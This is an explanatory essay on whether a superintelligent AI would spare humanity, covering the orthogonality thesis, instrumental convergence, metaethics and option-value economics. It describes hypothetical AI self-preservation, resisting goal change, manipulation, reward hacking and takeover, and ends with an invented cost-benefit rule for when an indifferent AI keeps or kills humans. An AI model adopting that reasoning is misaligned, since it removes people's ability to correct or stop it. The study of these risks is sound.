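# Would a superintelligent AI keep humans around? Well-grounded reasons, unpredictable choices and the probability of extinction

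## The two positions and the terms they use

A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every cognitive task. The philosopher Nick Bostrom included scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills among those tasks in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003). A chess computer therefore does not qualify, and neither does a company or the scientific community, because each does many things worse than a single person can. Bostrom thought the first superintelligence would be very powerful and quite possibly unrivaled, able to bring about almost any outcome and stop anyone who tried to prevent it.

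The question is whether humans would survive as humans if a superintelligence had the power to decide what becomes of humanity. Answering it would not settle whether anyone will build such a system, when, or whether intelligence alone would give it that much power. The AI researcher Toby Walsh doubts that it would. In *How would AI kill all humans?*, a CNA commentary of September 2026, he points out that even a very intelligent machine would run into planning permissions, courts and protesters.

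The question reached a wide public that same month. Franzen (2026) recounts in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* that the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic on 8 September and accused Anthropic and his previous employer, OpenAI, of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, then estimated the probability of human extinction from AI within ten years at above 10%. Franzen worries more about people who use AI to oppress and kill other people.

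### What could happen to humans

Humans could fail to survive as humans through extinction or conversion. Extinction means that every human dies. Conversion means that humans become something else without their informed consent: raw material, altered minds, unwanted digital copies or substitutes. Bostrom expected a superintelligence to quickly develop fine-grained control of human mood and motivation, as well as uploading, which means scanning a brain closely enough to run the same mind on a computer. He listed uploading as a benefit that people might choose in order to live longer, which would not count as conversion because they would have consented.

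Extinction and conversion overlap in one case, because an AI that turned every human body into raw material would also have killed everyone. But a survey question about extinction can miss altered minds and unwanted copies, because these leave something that may still be called human.

In the two remaining outcomes, humans survive as humans. Under disempowerment, they live on but have lost control over their collective future. Under flourishing, they live well, perhaps far better than now, with disease and poverty gone. These outcomes can overlap because humans might flourish without control. The friendly superintelligence that Bostrom hoped for would itself be unrivalled. He also warned of a "false utopia", a state that people today might judge desirable but in which things essential to human flourishing have been permanently lost. A superintelligence could therefore keep humans around in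 some futures that few people would choose.

### The two arguments

One answer rests on the quality of a superintelligence's reasoning. In premises, it runs:

1. A superintelligence would reason better than any human.
2. The better an agent reasons, the less it acts rashly or without well-grounded reasons.
3. So a superintelligence would not destroy or convert humanity without well-grounded reasons.
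4. There is no well-grounded reason to destroy or convert humanity.
5. So a superintelligence with the power to decide would let humans survive as humans.

Line 3 permits destruction for a good enough reason, so the argument for safety also depends on line 4. Most of the popular case for this position is a defence of line 4. Kornetzke (2026), in *Morning Musings on AI Superintelligence*, supposes the worst case, an autonomous AI that has goals incompatible with ours and regards humans as a threat, and asks why it would exterminate us even then. Such an AI could negotiate, deter, manipulate, or make itself indispensable. It could also leave, since the Solar System holds vastly more matter and energy than the Earth does. And if it cared about knowledge, he adds, destroying the biosphere would be like burning the only copy of a library that took four billion years to write. Some of these alternatives,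 such as successful manipulation, would leave humans alive but disempowered.

The other answer rests on the limits of human foresight:

1. Humans are less intelligent than a superintelligence.
2. A less intelligent agent cannot foresee what a more intelligent one will finally decide.
3. So humans cannot foresee what a superintelligence would finally decide to do with them.
4. Where people cannot foresee a decision, they have no assurance about its outcome.
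5. So humans have no assurance that they would survive.

Walsh, with some irritation, presents the popular version as a catch-22 in which asking a human what a superintelligence might do is like asking the family dog to imagine thermonuclear war. He ranks it as the vaguest and least probable of five extinction scenarios. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy gives a scholarly version in *Unpredictability of AI* (2019), where he argues for line 2 by contradiction. A person who could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions could make the same decisions, and would then be as smart as the superintelligence, which the definition rules out. He allows that humans might still predict better than chance.

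The second argument concludes only that humans have no assurance of survival. Survival may still be likely, and the same ignorance means that no one can be assured of extinction either. But the argument conflicts with the first, which ends in the kind of forecast that the second rules out. It also conflicts with confident forecasts of doom, and Kornetzke uses this to argue that anyone who imagines an AI inventing ways past every human defence must also allow that it might invent a way out of its conflict with humans.

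### Two readings of "well-grounded reasons"

The first argument depends on the phrase "well-grounded reasons", which has two meanings. In the first sense, a reason is well grounded if acting on it serves the agent's final goals, whatever they are. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, while an instrumental goal is something it wants because it helps to achieve another goal. In the second sense, a reason is well grounded if it is good in itself, so the suffering an act would cause counts against the act even for an agent that does not care about suffering.

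*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning, which fits only the first reading. Bostrom argues that an agent could have this skill to perfection and still lack the sensitivity to "objective reason" that some philosophers require of a fully rational being. From this he draws the orthogonality thesis, that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal.

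His illustration, which goes back to the 2003 essay, is the paperclip maximizer, a superintelligence whose one final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It turns the Earth, and then growing regions of space, into paperclip factories, and it resists any attempt to change that goal. It doesn't have to hate people or reason badly to do this. It is an indifferent AI, meaning one whose final goals give no weight, for or against, to what happens to humans. It would have excellent reasons, in the first sense of "reasons", for each thing it did.

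The orthogonality thesis concerns which goals an intelligent system could have, not how likely it is to have them. Writers on AI risk often confuse the two, as the essay *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* argues at length. Bostrom attached caveats even to the claim about possibility. A very simple system may lack the memory to hold complicated goals, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. Philosophers also dispute the thesis's role in the argument for extinction risk. Müller and Cannon (2021), for instance, suspect that the argument relies on two different notions of intelligence.

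The first argument has a different problem under each reading of "well-grounded reasons". If these are reasons that serve the agent's own goals, line 2 is close to true by definition, because good instrumental reasoning consists in acting on such reasons. But line 4 then means that destroying humanity would serve no goal the AI has, which is false for the paperclip maximizer. If they are reasons that are good in themselves, most people will grant line 4, but line 2 then means that greater intelligence makes an agent act on such reasons, which contradicts the orthogonality thesis. The argument looks compelling only if the reader takes line 2 in the first sense and line 4 in the second. To repair it, a defender must show either that intelligence brings good goals with it or that sparing humans would serve nearly any goal.

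Bostrom wrote in 2003 that, to the extent that ethics is a matter of finding correct answers by reasoning, a superintelligence could do it better than human thinkers. This covers only what a superintelligence could work out, so it does not supply the first repair. Bostrom left what the system would care about to its designers, who would have to specify its original motivations.

### Means that serve almost any goal

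The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro supplied the basis for explaining why a paperclip maximizer would concern itself with humans at all. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show certain drives, meaning "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". Four years later Bostrom restated the idea as the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that agents with very different final goals would tend to seek the same means, because those means raise the chance of achieving a wide range of goals in a wide range of situations. Bostrom disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. He noted that people do not have a drive to file their tax returns, although filing them helps with many other aims.

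Bostrom described five such means, and the paperclip maximizer has a use for each:

- **Self-preservation.** A machine that somebody has switched off makes no more paperclips.
- **Keeping its final goal.** If its makers changed the goal to something else, its future self would produce fewer paperclips, and it evaluates that prospect by its present goal.
- **Cognitive enhancement.** Better reasoning leads to better plans for making paperclips.
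- **Better technology.** More efficient factories get more paperclips out of the same steel.
- **Resources.** Matter and energy are what paperclips and factories consist of.

Two items on this list involve humans. Humans might switch the machine off or change its goal, which makes them a possible threat, and their bodies and planet are physical resources.

A modest goal may not remove the problem. Bostrom considers an AI that wants exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could still use extra resources to check repeatedly that there are 32 and that each meets the specification. Each check adds less certainty than the last, but if resources take no effort to acquire and the AI has no better use for them, it has no reason to stop. He grants that the conclusion may differ where resources are hard to acquire or where other agents of similar power compete for them.

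The tendency to preserve goals has exceptions too. Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018), in *AGI Safety Literature Review*, mention an agent that changes its own goals so that it always honours contracts, because others will then make deals with it. The thesis is therefore a claim about tendencies, and researchers have since tested it in formal models. The thesis undermines the first argument's assumption that an AI with no interest in humans would leave them alone. An AI that cooperates for instrumental reasons will stop when those reasons no longer apply. Bostrom warned that an AI which behaved well because that served its goal would turn on humans as soon as it expected to achieve more by destroying them.

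### Two readings of "unpredictable"

The second argument has a similar ambiguity. Calling a superintelligence unpredictable may mean that nobody can tell what it will do, or that nobody can tell what it wants. Yampolskiy defines unpredictability in the first way, as the inability to predict an intelligent system's specific actions "even if we know terminal goals of the system" ("terminal goals" is another term for final goals). He adds that in most real cases people may not know the goal precisely either, or may know it only in abstract terms such as "make the world better".

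If an AI's goal is known and only its actions are unknown, the outcome may be easy to forecast. No engineer could say in advance how a paperclip maximizer would lay out its factories or get past its guards, but anyone who knew its goal could predict that it would make a great many paperclips. Writers on AI use the term "Vingean uncertainty", after the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge, for being unable to predict a smarter agent's actions while being fairly sure that it will reach its goal. On this reading, line 4 of the second argument fails, because people who knew that an AI's final goal was human welfare, properly understood, could have considerable assurance of surviving without foreseeing any of its decisions.

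When the goals are unknown, line 4 looks much stronger, because humans are then ignorant of the outcome itself. But the first two lines no longer support the conclusion. Humans' lower intelligence explains why they cannot anticipate a superintelligence's moves, but it does not by itself explain why they would be ignorant of its goals. That depends on how its makers built it and how well they can examine the result. The gap in intelligence might contribute, since a cleverer agent could conceal what it wants. A goal as loose as "make the world better" also makes the two kinds of ignorance hard to separate, because a superintelligence might satisfy it in ways that no human had thought of. Still, the pessimist needs a separate argument that the goals would be unknown, because the proof covers only unknown actions.

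If instrumental convergence holds, observers who know nothing about the AI's final goal can still expect it to protect itself and gather resources. But, as Bostrom stressed, they could not predict the specific steps it would take.

### Prior and conditional probabilities

People who estimate the probability of these outcomes are often answering different questions. A prior probability is the probability someone gives an outcome before considering a particular body of evidence, such as the behaviour of current AI models. A conditional probability is the probability of an outcome assuming something else happens. A probability can be both, as when someone holds a prior for extinction conditional on takeover and revises it as evidence comes in. Takeover here means AI systems seizing effectively all power against the intentions of the people who built them.

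Writing P for probability and a vertical bar for "supposing that", the overall figure breaks down as follows:

P(extinction) = P(takeover) × P(extinction | takeover) + P(no takeover) × P(extinction | no takeover)

Hubinger estimated the term on the left, with a limit of ten years. *The Problem* (2024), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation known for its pessimism, predicts an unprecedented catastrophe if anyone develops smarter-than-human AI this decade, so its prediction is conditional on the system being built. The two arguments above bear mainly on P(extinction | takeover) and on the corresponding term for conversion. They don't match these terms exactly, because a superintelligence could also decide humanity's fate without a takeover if its builders deliberately gave it the power.

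Two people can agree on the overall probability of extinction but disagree about how it would come about. In an invented example, one person puts the chance of an AI takeover at 50% and the chance of extinction after a takeover at 20%, while another puts them at 20% and 50%. Leaving aside extinction by other routes, both arrive at 10%. The first person thinks a takeover is more likely than the second does, but also thinks the AI would be more likely to let people live.

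## Whether better reasoning would give an AI better goals

One way to repair the argument for safety is to show that intelligence leads to good goals. A superintelligence would understand physics, economics and human psychology better than anyone, so it would be strange if it failed to see that wiping out humanity to make paperclips is wrong, or at least pointless. Once it saw this, it would stop. This reasoning assumes that the AI would come to know what is right and that this knowledge would change what it does. Most of the philosophical dispute is about the second assumption.

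### Two senses of "intelligence"

In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Müller and Cannon (2021) oppose the argument that superintelligence threatens humanity with extinction. They reduce it to two premises, the orthogonality thesis and the claim that superintelligence is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. Together these seem to imply that an AI nobody can stop might have goals incompatible with human survival. Müller and Cannon accept both premises, but only with a different meaning of "intelligence" in each. The premise about control concerns general intelligence, the human kind and more of it, while the orthogonality thesis concerns instrumental intelligence, or skill at finding means to a given goal. An argument is invalid if its central word changes meaning between premises, so they ask whether both premises could be true under either meaning.

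Müller and Cannon argue that instrumental intelligence alone would not make an AI a threat to human survival, although such an AI could still do very serious damage if people designed or used it badly. Programs that play Go far better than any human have plenty of instrumental intelligence but threaten nobody, because they never consider anything beyond the board. Omohundro imagined a chess computer that works out that more computing power would help it win, and perhaps that killing everyone would too. To reach those conclusions, the machine has to stop treating the chessboard as its whole problem. Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier, who finds good ways to carry out an order, with a general, who keeps reconsidering what the problem is and may give up a battle to win the war. A machine that could wipe out humanity would have to think like the general, and they ask why such a machine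 would never question whether winning at chess is worthwhile.

Müller and Cannon see no reason to believe the orthogonality thesis if the AI has general intelligence. Humans have general intelligence, and they reflect on their goals, sometimes revise them and sometimes act on the revision. Müller and Cannon list thoughts that a vastly improved Go program might have. For the extinction argument to work, the program must realise that it cannot win if someone turns it off, and that killing all humans would improve its chances. But apparently it must never realise that keeping a promise is better than breaking one, or that some things matter more than Go. Müller and Cannon find the line between these thoughts arbitrary.

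The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), he writes that he would struggle to name any part of intelligence, including ethical reasoning, that does not serve some goal. In discussing the list of thoughts, he distinguishes being able to consider a proposition from being able to conclude that it is true. A superintelligence could consider anything a human can, but greater intelligence makes false conclusions harder to reach, such as that the moon is made of green cheese. If "better" means "leading to more victories at Go", then the claim that keeping promises is better, other things being equal, is false, and a superintelligent Go player would know that.

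A commenter on *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid?*, a post that presents Müller and Cannon's paper, makes the same point with a human example. In the example, a woman has excellent evidence that everyone alive is locked in a secret prison, that the people around her are simulations without feelings, and that a game of Go will decide whether the prisoners go free or suffer forever. She would bribe her opponent, guard her own life and keep promises only as far as her reputation required. She could still think about ethics perfectly well. A machine that cared only about Go would behave the same way without believing any of this.

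### Why a reasoner might keep a bad goal

Müller and Cannon list four ways in which an AI might fail to improve its goals: it might be unable to reflect on them, be able to reflect but not inclined to, reflect but never revise them, or revise them but not act on the revision. Häggström rules out the first because a superintelligence can by definition do what humans can, and the last because an AI's goals are simply whatever its actions aim at. He regards how often it would reflect on its final goals as an open question, but expects that it would usually reflect without revising them.

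His reason is the same one almost any agent has for keeping its final goal. A paperclip maximizer that wondered whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal would still judge by the number of paperclips, so it would keep its original goal without reasoning badly or avoiding the question.

The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such an intelligent machine could not rise above this narrow view. Häggström replied that a machine that did so would never have had paperclips as its final goal. Its real goal would have been something like "make paperclips until a worthier goal turns up". He has since admitted that this reply is somewhat circular, because it assumes that an intelligent agent can have a fixed final goal, which is what his opponents doubt.

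Bargaining, however, can give an AI a reason to change its goal. In one of Häggström's examples, a stronger AI threatens to destroy every paperclip it finds unless a paperclip maximizer adopts the goal of preserving ecosystems, and promises to maintain a heap of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips if it does. The maximizer agrees because this will result in more paperclips. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) sets out when such a change makes sense. The AI must expect the change to serve its old goal better, it must care how other agents treat it, and those agents must be able to observe its goal at least partly.

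Their paper opens with a story in which this saves humanity. A paperclip maximizer of roughly human intelligence realises that its programmers will probably switch it off and won't believe a promise to look after them. So it rewrites its goal to include their wishes, and later the flourishing of everyone else. By the time it could turn people into paperclips, it no longer wants to. Humanity survives only because the AI changed while it was still weak and humans could check that the change was real. The same analysis implies that an AI which quickly became far more powerful than everyone around it would have no such reason to change its goal.

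### Moral realism, cognitivism and internalism

Häggström takes "better" to mean "better by the agent's own goal". Moral realists disagree, because they hold that some moral claims are objectively true, so that killing everyone for paperclips would be wrong whatever the killer wanted. Häggström doubts moral realism, but he regards it as the most promising argument for people who think intelligence would restrain an AI. He argues that they would need two further claims.

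- **Moral realism**: there is an objectively true morality.
- **Moral cognitivism**: any sufficiently intelligent agent can find out what it is. (Philosophers more often use the word for the view that moral statements express beliefs, which can be true or false.)
- **Moral internalism**: any sufficiently intelligent agent that knows the true morality will act on it.

If moral realism is false, there is no moral truth for the AI to find. Even if there is one, the best reasoner might be unable to discover it unless cognitivism also holds. And without internalism, the AI could accept that killing humans breaks the Ten Commandments, or increases suffering, and reply, "Yes, but so what, I care about winning Go games". Häggström calls the combination of these three claims the "Moral Realism Tall Order".

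Probably only a minority of specialists in metaethics accept both moral realism and internalism. *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (Dung, 2024) cites the 2020 PhilPapers survey, the largest poll of professional philosophers, in which about 65% of these specialists accepted or leaned towards realism and about 41% accepted or leaned towards internalism. If the two views were independent, about 27% would hold both. The true share is probably lower, because Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to reject internalism.

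Many internalists also hold a weaker view than Häggström's argument requires. They say that moral judgement motivates people who are psychologically normal, or practically rational, or that it gives them a motive that other motives can override. It is hard to say what "psychologically normal" would mean for a machine. Lu (2026), in *Meta-ethics and AI*, expects this sort of difficulty with many familiar theories because philosophers formulated them for humans, and suggests that they may need substantial revision before they apply to AI.

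There may also be a position between the orthogonality thesis and the Tall Order. Following a suggestion by Stuart Armstrong, Häggström imagines an AI's final goal changing as the AI reflects, and asks where it could settle. Under the orthogonality thesis it could settle almost anywhere, and under the Tall Order only on the goal that morality prescribes. But there might be several goals on which it could settle. Another reader of the post about Müller and Cannon's paper imagines an American nationalist and a Chinese nationalist who both grow steadily more intelligent. Neither changes sides, because their loyalties came from history and not from an argument. If AI goals behaved like this, reflection would eliminate some bad goals and leave others, and the outcome would depend heavily on the AI's initial goals.

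### Moral knowledge without moral motivation

Dung rejects two arguments for the view that a superintelligence must be moral. One is that whatever makes someone good at reasoning in general should also help with moral reasoning. The philosopher Peter Railton adds evidence that psychopaths have cognitive deficits, and suggests that learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to morally relevant facts depend on each other. If so, an immoral superintelligence might be possible but would be unlikely to arise.

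Dung replies that this confuses abilities with goals. The orthogonality thesis allows a superintelligence to be the world's best at answering "What ought I to do?" and at writing ethics papers. It implies only that the superintelligence might not care about the answer. In a short summary of the article, Dung gives the example of a footballer who wants his team to win. The footballer has a reason not to start wanting something else, because he might then join the opposing side.

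But people do revise their deepest goals, sometimes for moral reasons. Dung offers two explanations of why an AI might differ. Perhaps the final goals of humans are basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which people do not revise either. This is not very convincing, since a hunger striker refuses food for the sake of a principle, although Dung could reply that the striker still has the drive and overrides it. His better explanation is that developers train most leading AI systems at least partly by reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to maximise a reward that somebody else has specified, and that reward can be nearly anything. Systems trained to play video games have learned to move in circles forever because that collected points, and becoming more skilled did not make their goal more sensible.

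Dung leaves open whether a system that can handle the whole range of real-world problems could be trained with an arbitrary reward, as a game-player can. Perhaps only some rewards can produce abilities that broad, in which case the abilities would constrain the goals. That possibility is also the best hope for Railton's view, because if an AI could not learn to understand the world without coming to care about some of the right things, it would not matter that caring and understanding are different.

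Dung also rejects the argument from moral realism and internalism. According to this argument, if there are moral truths, a superintelligence would know them, and if moral judgement necessarily motivates, it would act on them. Dung grants internalism in its strongest form but still thinks the argument fails, because internalism is a claim about what counts as a moral judgement and does not predict how any agent will behave. He considers a professor of moral philosophy who gives excellent ethical advice but feels no inclination to follow it. Internalists can accept that such a person could exist. They would say that the professor is not sincerely judging anything to be wrong and only uses the word as other people do. They would say the same of a superintelligence that announced "killing is wrong" and then turned everyone into paperclips.

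A realist could answer that an AI which cannot make a sincere moral judgement lacks a piece of knowledge, and so is not superintelligent. But a superintelligence needs to excel only at *nearly* every cognitive task, and this AI could still predict exactly what a sincere moral judge would say, and plan and persuade just as well. Müller and Cannon saw that their opponents might appeal to moral insight without motivation, and asked whether that is possible. Kant, for one, thought that greater rationality brings both better moral insight and a stronger motive to act on it. Müller and Cannon also pointed out that an AI might lack motivation altogether, and that it is unclear whether such an AI would be dangerous.

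### Other routes to benevolence

Fox and Shulman (2010), in *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence*, consider three ways greater intelligence might make an agent kinder. The agent might treat others well because that serves its own purposes, acquire a lasting disposition to be benevolent, or come to value human welfare for its own sake. They conclude that each route is either insufficient or unlikely to work for a highly intelligent AI unless people deliberately design it to.

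Self-interested kindness is unreliable because it depends on circumstances. *Can non-benevolent super-intelligence persist?*, a summary by the blogger Lincoln Cannon (2010) of a talk by Joshua Fox, reports Fox's view that such kindness results from other people's capacity to monitor, punish and reward, which humans may not have over a superintelligence. Prudence might give an AI reasons to spare humans that do not depend on human power, but these reasons would still be instrumental. A lasting disposition would be safer. The AI in Miller and colleagues' story acquires one when it rewrites its own goal, but it needed a special reason to do so.

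In *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2023) argues that the third route, in which an agent comes to value others for their own sake, is more likely to work than its critics allow. He accepts only a weaker form of the orthogonality thesis, which he calls the "Pretty Large Angle Thesis". He grants that a superintelligence could care about nothing but paperclips, just as some brilliant people care mostly about heroin, but he thinks somebody would normally have to make an effort to produce such a mismatch between intelligence and goals. He argues that education has improved people's goals as well as their ability to achieve them, and he credits it with the abolition of slavery and the emancipation of women. He also calls the Second World War a civilisation-scale test of the orthogonality thesis, and says that the more moral side won partly because it attracted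 the better thinkers.

Aaronson concedes that a paperclip maximizer is possible and doubts only that such a goal is likely, so describing one does not refute him. But his evidence is weaker than it looks, because many of the scientists who left Germany and Austria were Jewish or had Jewish families. They had an obvious reason to oppose Hitler, so their opposition is little evidence of how intelligence affects people's values.

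According to a reply posted under the essay *The orthogonality thesis is not obviously true*, the knowledge people gain from education helps them achieve their goals, and most people already have some moral goals, such as reducing the suffering of those around them. On this view, more knowledge would not give moral goals to an agent that started with none. Human examples are also a narrow sample. Bostrom observed that the philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill, who seem so different, had nearly identical brains compared with the full range of possible minds. Still, a system that has learned from a vast amount of human writing is not a mind picked at random from that range, and Aaronson's analogies may fit it better than they would fit a paperclip maximizer written from scratch.

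### Goals that an AI would have to work out

The philosopher Steve Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, points out that even "maximise paperclips" is a vague goal. It leaves unclear whether staples count, or a clip 20 nanometres long, or a clip that can never hold paper because the paper and the people who used it have all become clips. Programmers could not answer every such question in advance, so the AI would have to work out for itself what its final goal was.

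An agent needs a standard of correctness to learn anything, but any standard it could use to correct its final goal would seem to be its real final goal. Petersen suggests that the standard could be coherence, meaning that the agent's goals, beliefs and plans fit together. Coherence is definite enough to guide reasoning but too formal to be a goal.

He then argues that coherence leads to ethics. A coherent agent has to cooperate with its future selves, or it will keep undoing its plans. If the agent is software that can copy itself, its future selves are not sharply distinct from its descendants. Its purposes are not sharply distinct from those of the people who built it either, since it exists to continue their project. So it would ask what they wanted paperclips for, and would make useful ones. Its builders were in turn continuing other people's projects, so those people's goals also become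 relevant. Petersen thinks that an agent that tries to make its goals cohere with everybody's is doing something very close to ethical reasoning.

The backward step is the most doubtful. An AI could use its makers' intentions as evidence of what they meant by "paperclip" without adopting those intentions as its own. People use contraception even though they know that natural selection shaped their desires because those desires led to reproduction. Petersen mentions the philosopher Allan Gibbard's example of a perfectly coherent Caligula who wants as much suffering as possible, which shows that coherence alone is not enough to make goals good. He also admits that if the goal specified the exact alloy, shape and size of every clip in advance, the AI would have nothing to learn and "we would still be in serious trouble". He puts the chance that superintelligences would automatically be ethical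 at about 30%.

Working out a goal could also go wrong in a less dangerous way. Corabi (2017), in *Superintelligence as Moral Philosopher*, sees a realistic possibility that a superintelligence would be unable to act because the goals it might adopt would conflict, though he does not claim to have reached a firm conclusion. Humans would survive such an AI, but perhaps not for long, because its developers would presumably keep changing it until it did something, and they would then face the original problem again.

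### Whether intelligence and values develop together

In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (August 2026), the cyberneticist Francis Heylighen goes further than Aaronson or Petersen, arguing that intelligence cannot work without a rich set of values. He says that knowledge and values evolved together in living things because both helped organisms to survive. Values direct an animal's attention. Without them, it would face the "frame problem" of being unable to examine everything that might be relevant. Even chess cannot be searched exhaustively, since about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns give 30<sup>60</sup>, or roughly 4 × 10<sup>88</sup>, sequences.

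Heylighen argues that language models avoid this problem by learning from human writing which continuations are plausible. People's values shape what they write, so the models learn those values along with the facts. A model asked to design a system that maximises paperclip production would never propose human flesh as a raw material, because nothing in its training would make that a plausible next step. An AI that forced itself to consider only paperclips would discard the filters that made it intelligent. He concludes that the orthogonality thesis does not apply to language models, and that a single-minded superintelligence could not carry out the plans that people fear.

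Heylighen's own example is evidence against the stronger conclusion. Chess programs cannot examine 10<sup>88</sup> sequences either, but they beat every human while pursuing a single goal. AlphaZero, a program made by Google DeepMind, learned which positions deserved attention by playing against itself, using only the results of the games. So training on a narrow goal can teach a system what is relevant to that goal. Heylighen would say that such shortcuts work only in restricted domains, and that the real world is far more open than a chessboard. That may be true, but it is an empirical claim about how much training with a narrow goal can achieve. Dung left that question open, and it cannot be settled by the size of the search space.

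Even if intelligence requires values, those values don't have to be good. A burglar's goals also help him pick out what is relevant, such as unlocked windows. Heylighen himself says that natural selection promotes selfishness, and he traces wars, coups and poisonings to the competitive drives it produced. Evolution is the only known case of intelligence and values developing together, and many of the values it produced were bad for others.

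His two grounds for reassurance are also in tension. He says that AI has no inherent values, only "acquired preferences", and so has no urge to dominate anyone. But he also says that acquired preferences lack the persistence of biological values. If so, a model's learned preference for not hurting people lacks persistence too, and further training might remove it. He discusses reward hacking, in which a system trained by reinforcement exploits loopholes in the measure of its success, and thinks developers still need to add safeguards against unethical behaviour.

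His argument does support the claim that an AI which has learned most of what it knows from people is less likely to end up with an utterly alien goal than an AI given a goal at random from all possible goals. Evidence about how firmly such learned values hold can come from existing models, but not from the frame problem.

### Why a moral AI might not keep humans

Even if the optimists are right that a superintelligence would discover the true morality and act on it, the values it discovers might differ from ours. Sekatskaya (2026), in *Against Coercion*, calls a related possibility "natural alignment", in which an AI comes to agree with people because it has discovered the same moral values. She thinks this could happen, but not while developers use those values to keep the AI under control, because an autonomous agent would not willingly preserve norms that people had turned against it.

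Müller and Cannon concede that some arguments favour the view that human extinction would be ethically the best outcome, although they do not wish to defend that view and note that extinction need not involve harming anyone. Häggström discusses a more alarming example from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Suppose that hedonistic utilitarianism is true, so that the right act is always the one that produces the greatest balance of pleasure over suffering. A moral superintelligence would then turn as much matter as it could into "hedonium", the arrangement of matter that yields the most pleasure per kilogram per second. Human brains are nowhere near that arrangement, so the AI would convert them, killing everybody for reasons that were fully well grounded. One moral realist discussing Müller and Cannon's paper was "virtually certain" that a world with the greatest possible utility would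 contain no humans.

Other moral theories would protect people. If everyone has a right not to be killed, or not to be turned into something else without consent, an AI that followed the true morality would leave humans alone even if hedonium would be happier. So humans survive by this route only if the AI follows the true morality and that morality favours keeping them. If Petersen's 30% is right for the first condition and the second has a 70% chance (an invented figure), the probability of both is 21%. Humans might also survive for other reasons.

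Dung suggests that if extinction really were morally good, people probably ought not to resist it. That may be right, but it would not make them any more likely to survive. Bostrom looked for a compromise in which humans might let a superintelligence turn almost the entire accessible universe into hedonium, a hundred billion galaxies of it, and keep one small preserve, such as the Milky Way, for themselves. But as Häggström's discussion makes clear, people could choose this compromise only if they could still decide which values to give the AI. If every superintelligence automatically followed the true morality, and that morality were hedonistic utilitarianism, it would convert the Milky Way as well.

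## Whether a cautious AI would keep humans because killing them cannot be undone

A superintelligence might spare humans even if it lacked good values. If killing them could never be undone, and they might later prove useful, even a paperclip maximizer would have a selfish reason to wait. This is the other way the argument for safety could be repaired, since it tries to show that sparing humans would serve nearly any goal.

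### The value of waiting

The reasoning comes from environmental economics. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) considered whether to develop a stretch of wilderness when development would be permanent and people were still learning what the wilderness was worth. A simple comparison of average costs and benefits makes development look too attractive because it ignores what people could learn by waiting. This benefit of keeping a choice open until people know more is called option value. Arrow and Fisher called it "quasi-option value" because other economists already used "option value" for something else.

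The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, uses the example of a forest that its owner can keep or turn into farmland. Suppose, with invented numbers, that farmland would earn 50 in this period and 50 in the next. The forest would earn 20 in this period. In the next, it would earn 140 if its plants yield a valuable medicine and 10 if they don't, and the two outcomes are equally likely.

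Clearing the forest now earns 100. Promising to keep it forever earns 20 now and an average of 75 later, for a total of 95. An owner who had to choose between these today would clear the forest. But an owner who can wait will keep the forest if it turns out to be worth 140, and otherwise earn 50 by clearing it. Waiting earns 20 now and an average of 95 later, for a total of 115, which is more than either of the other plans.

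Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates the model. In simplified notation, the value of being able to choose later is:

option value = E[max(K, F)] − max(E[K], E[F])

K is what the forest would earn in the next period, F is what farmland would earn, and E means the average over the possibilities. In the example this is 95 − 75 = 20. Option value is never negative, because someone who chooses after learning the facts does at least as well on average as someone who chooses before. It also doesn't depend on disliking risk, so an AI that isn't risk-averse could still take it into account. But it exists only because waiting brings information. If the owner could learn nothing about the plants, waiting would earn 95 and clearing the forest would be the better plan.

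The losses from delay can also outweigh the option value. If the forest earned nothing in the first period, waiting would again be worth only 95, so the owner should clear it at once, even though the option value is still 20.

A cautious AI might spare humans because killing them cannot be undone. Turchin (2017) addressed this argument to AI itself in *Message to Any Future AI*, an open letter that he hoped future systems would read early in their development. In a longer version with the same title, Turchin (2021) argues that the choice is lopsided because an AI can change its mind later only if it spares humans now.

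This reason for keeping humans is weaker if they are dangerous, because they might switch the AI off or build a rival, and the AI could not undo that either. The OECD chapter discusses a similar difficulty with climate change, where delaying action avoids spending money that can't be recovered but allows irreversible warming.

### A rule for an AI that does not care about people

Let *c* be the cost to the AI of keeping humans, *p* the chance that they later prove useful, and *V* how useful they would then be. Both *c* and *V* are shares of everything the AI could hope to achieve, such as all the paperclips it might ever make. An AI that cares only about its own goal should keep humans if

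*c* < *pV*

Suppose that keeping humans reduces what the AI could achieve by one billionth. If there is one chance in ten thousand that humans will prove useful, and they would then add a thousandth to its achievements, the expected gain *pV* is one ten-millionth. That is a hundred times the loss, so the AI keeps them. If the chance is one in a million and the gain is a ten-thousandth, *pV* is a tenth of the loss, and the AI kills them.

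The danger that humans pose belongs in the rule as well. Let *D* be the chance that humans would damage the AI's plans because it had let them live, multiplied by the share of its achievements that it would lose. The AI should then keep humans only if *pV* − *D* is greater than *c*. These invented cases show how easily the answer changes:

| Humans are | *pV* | *c* | *D* | Better for the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
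| possibly useful, harmless | 10<sup>−7</sup> | 10<sup>−9</sup> | 0 | Keep them |
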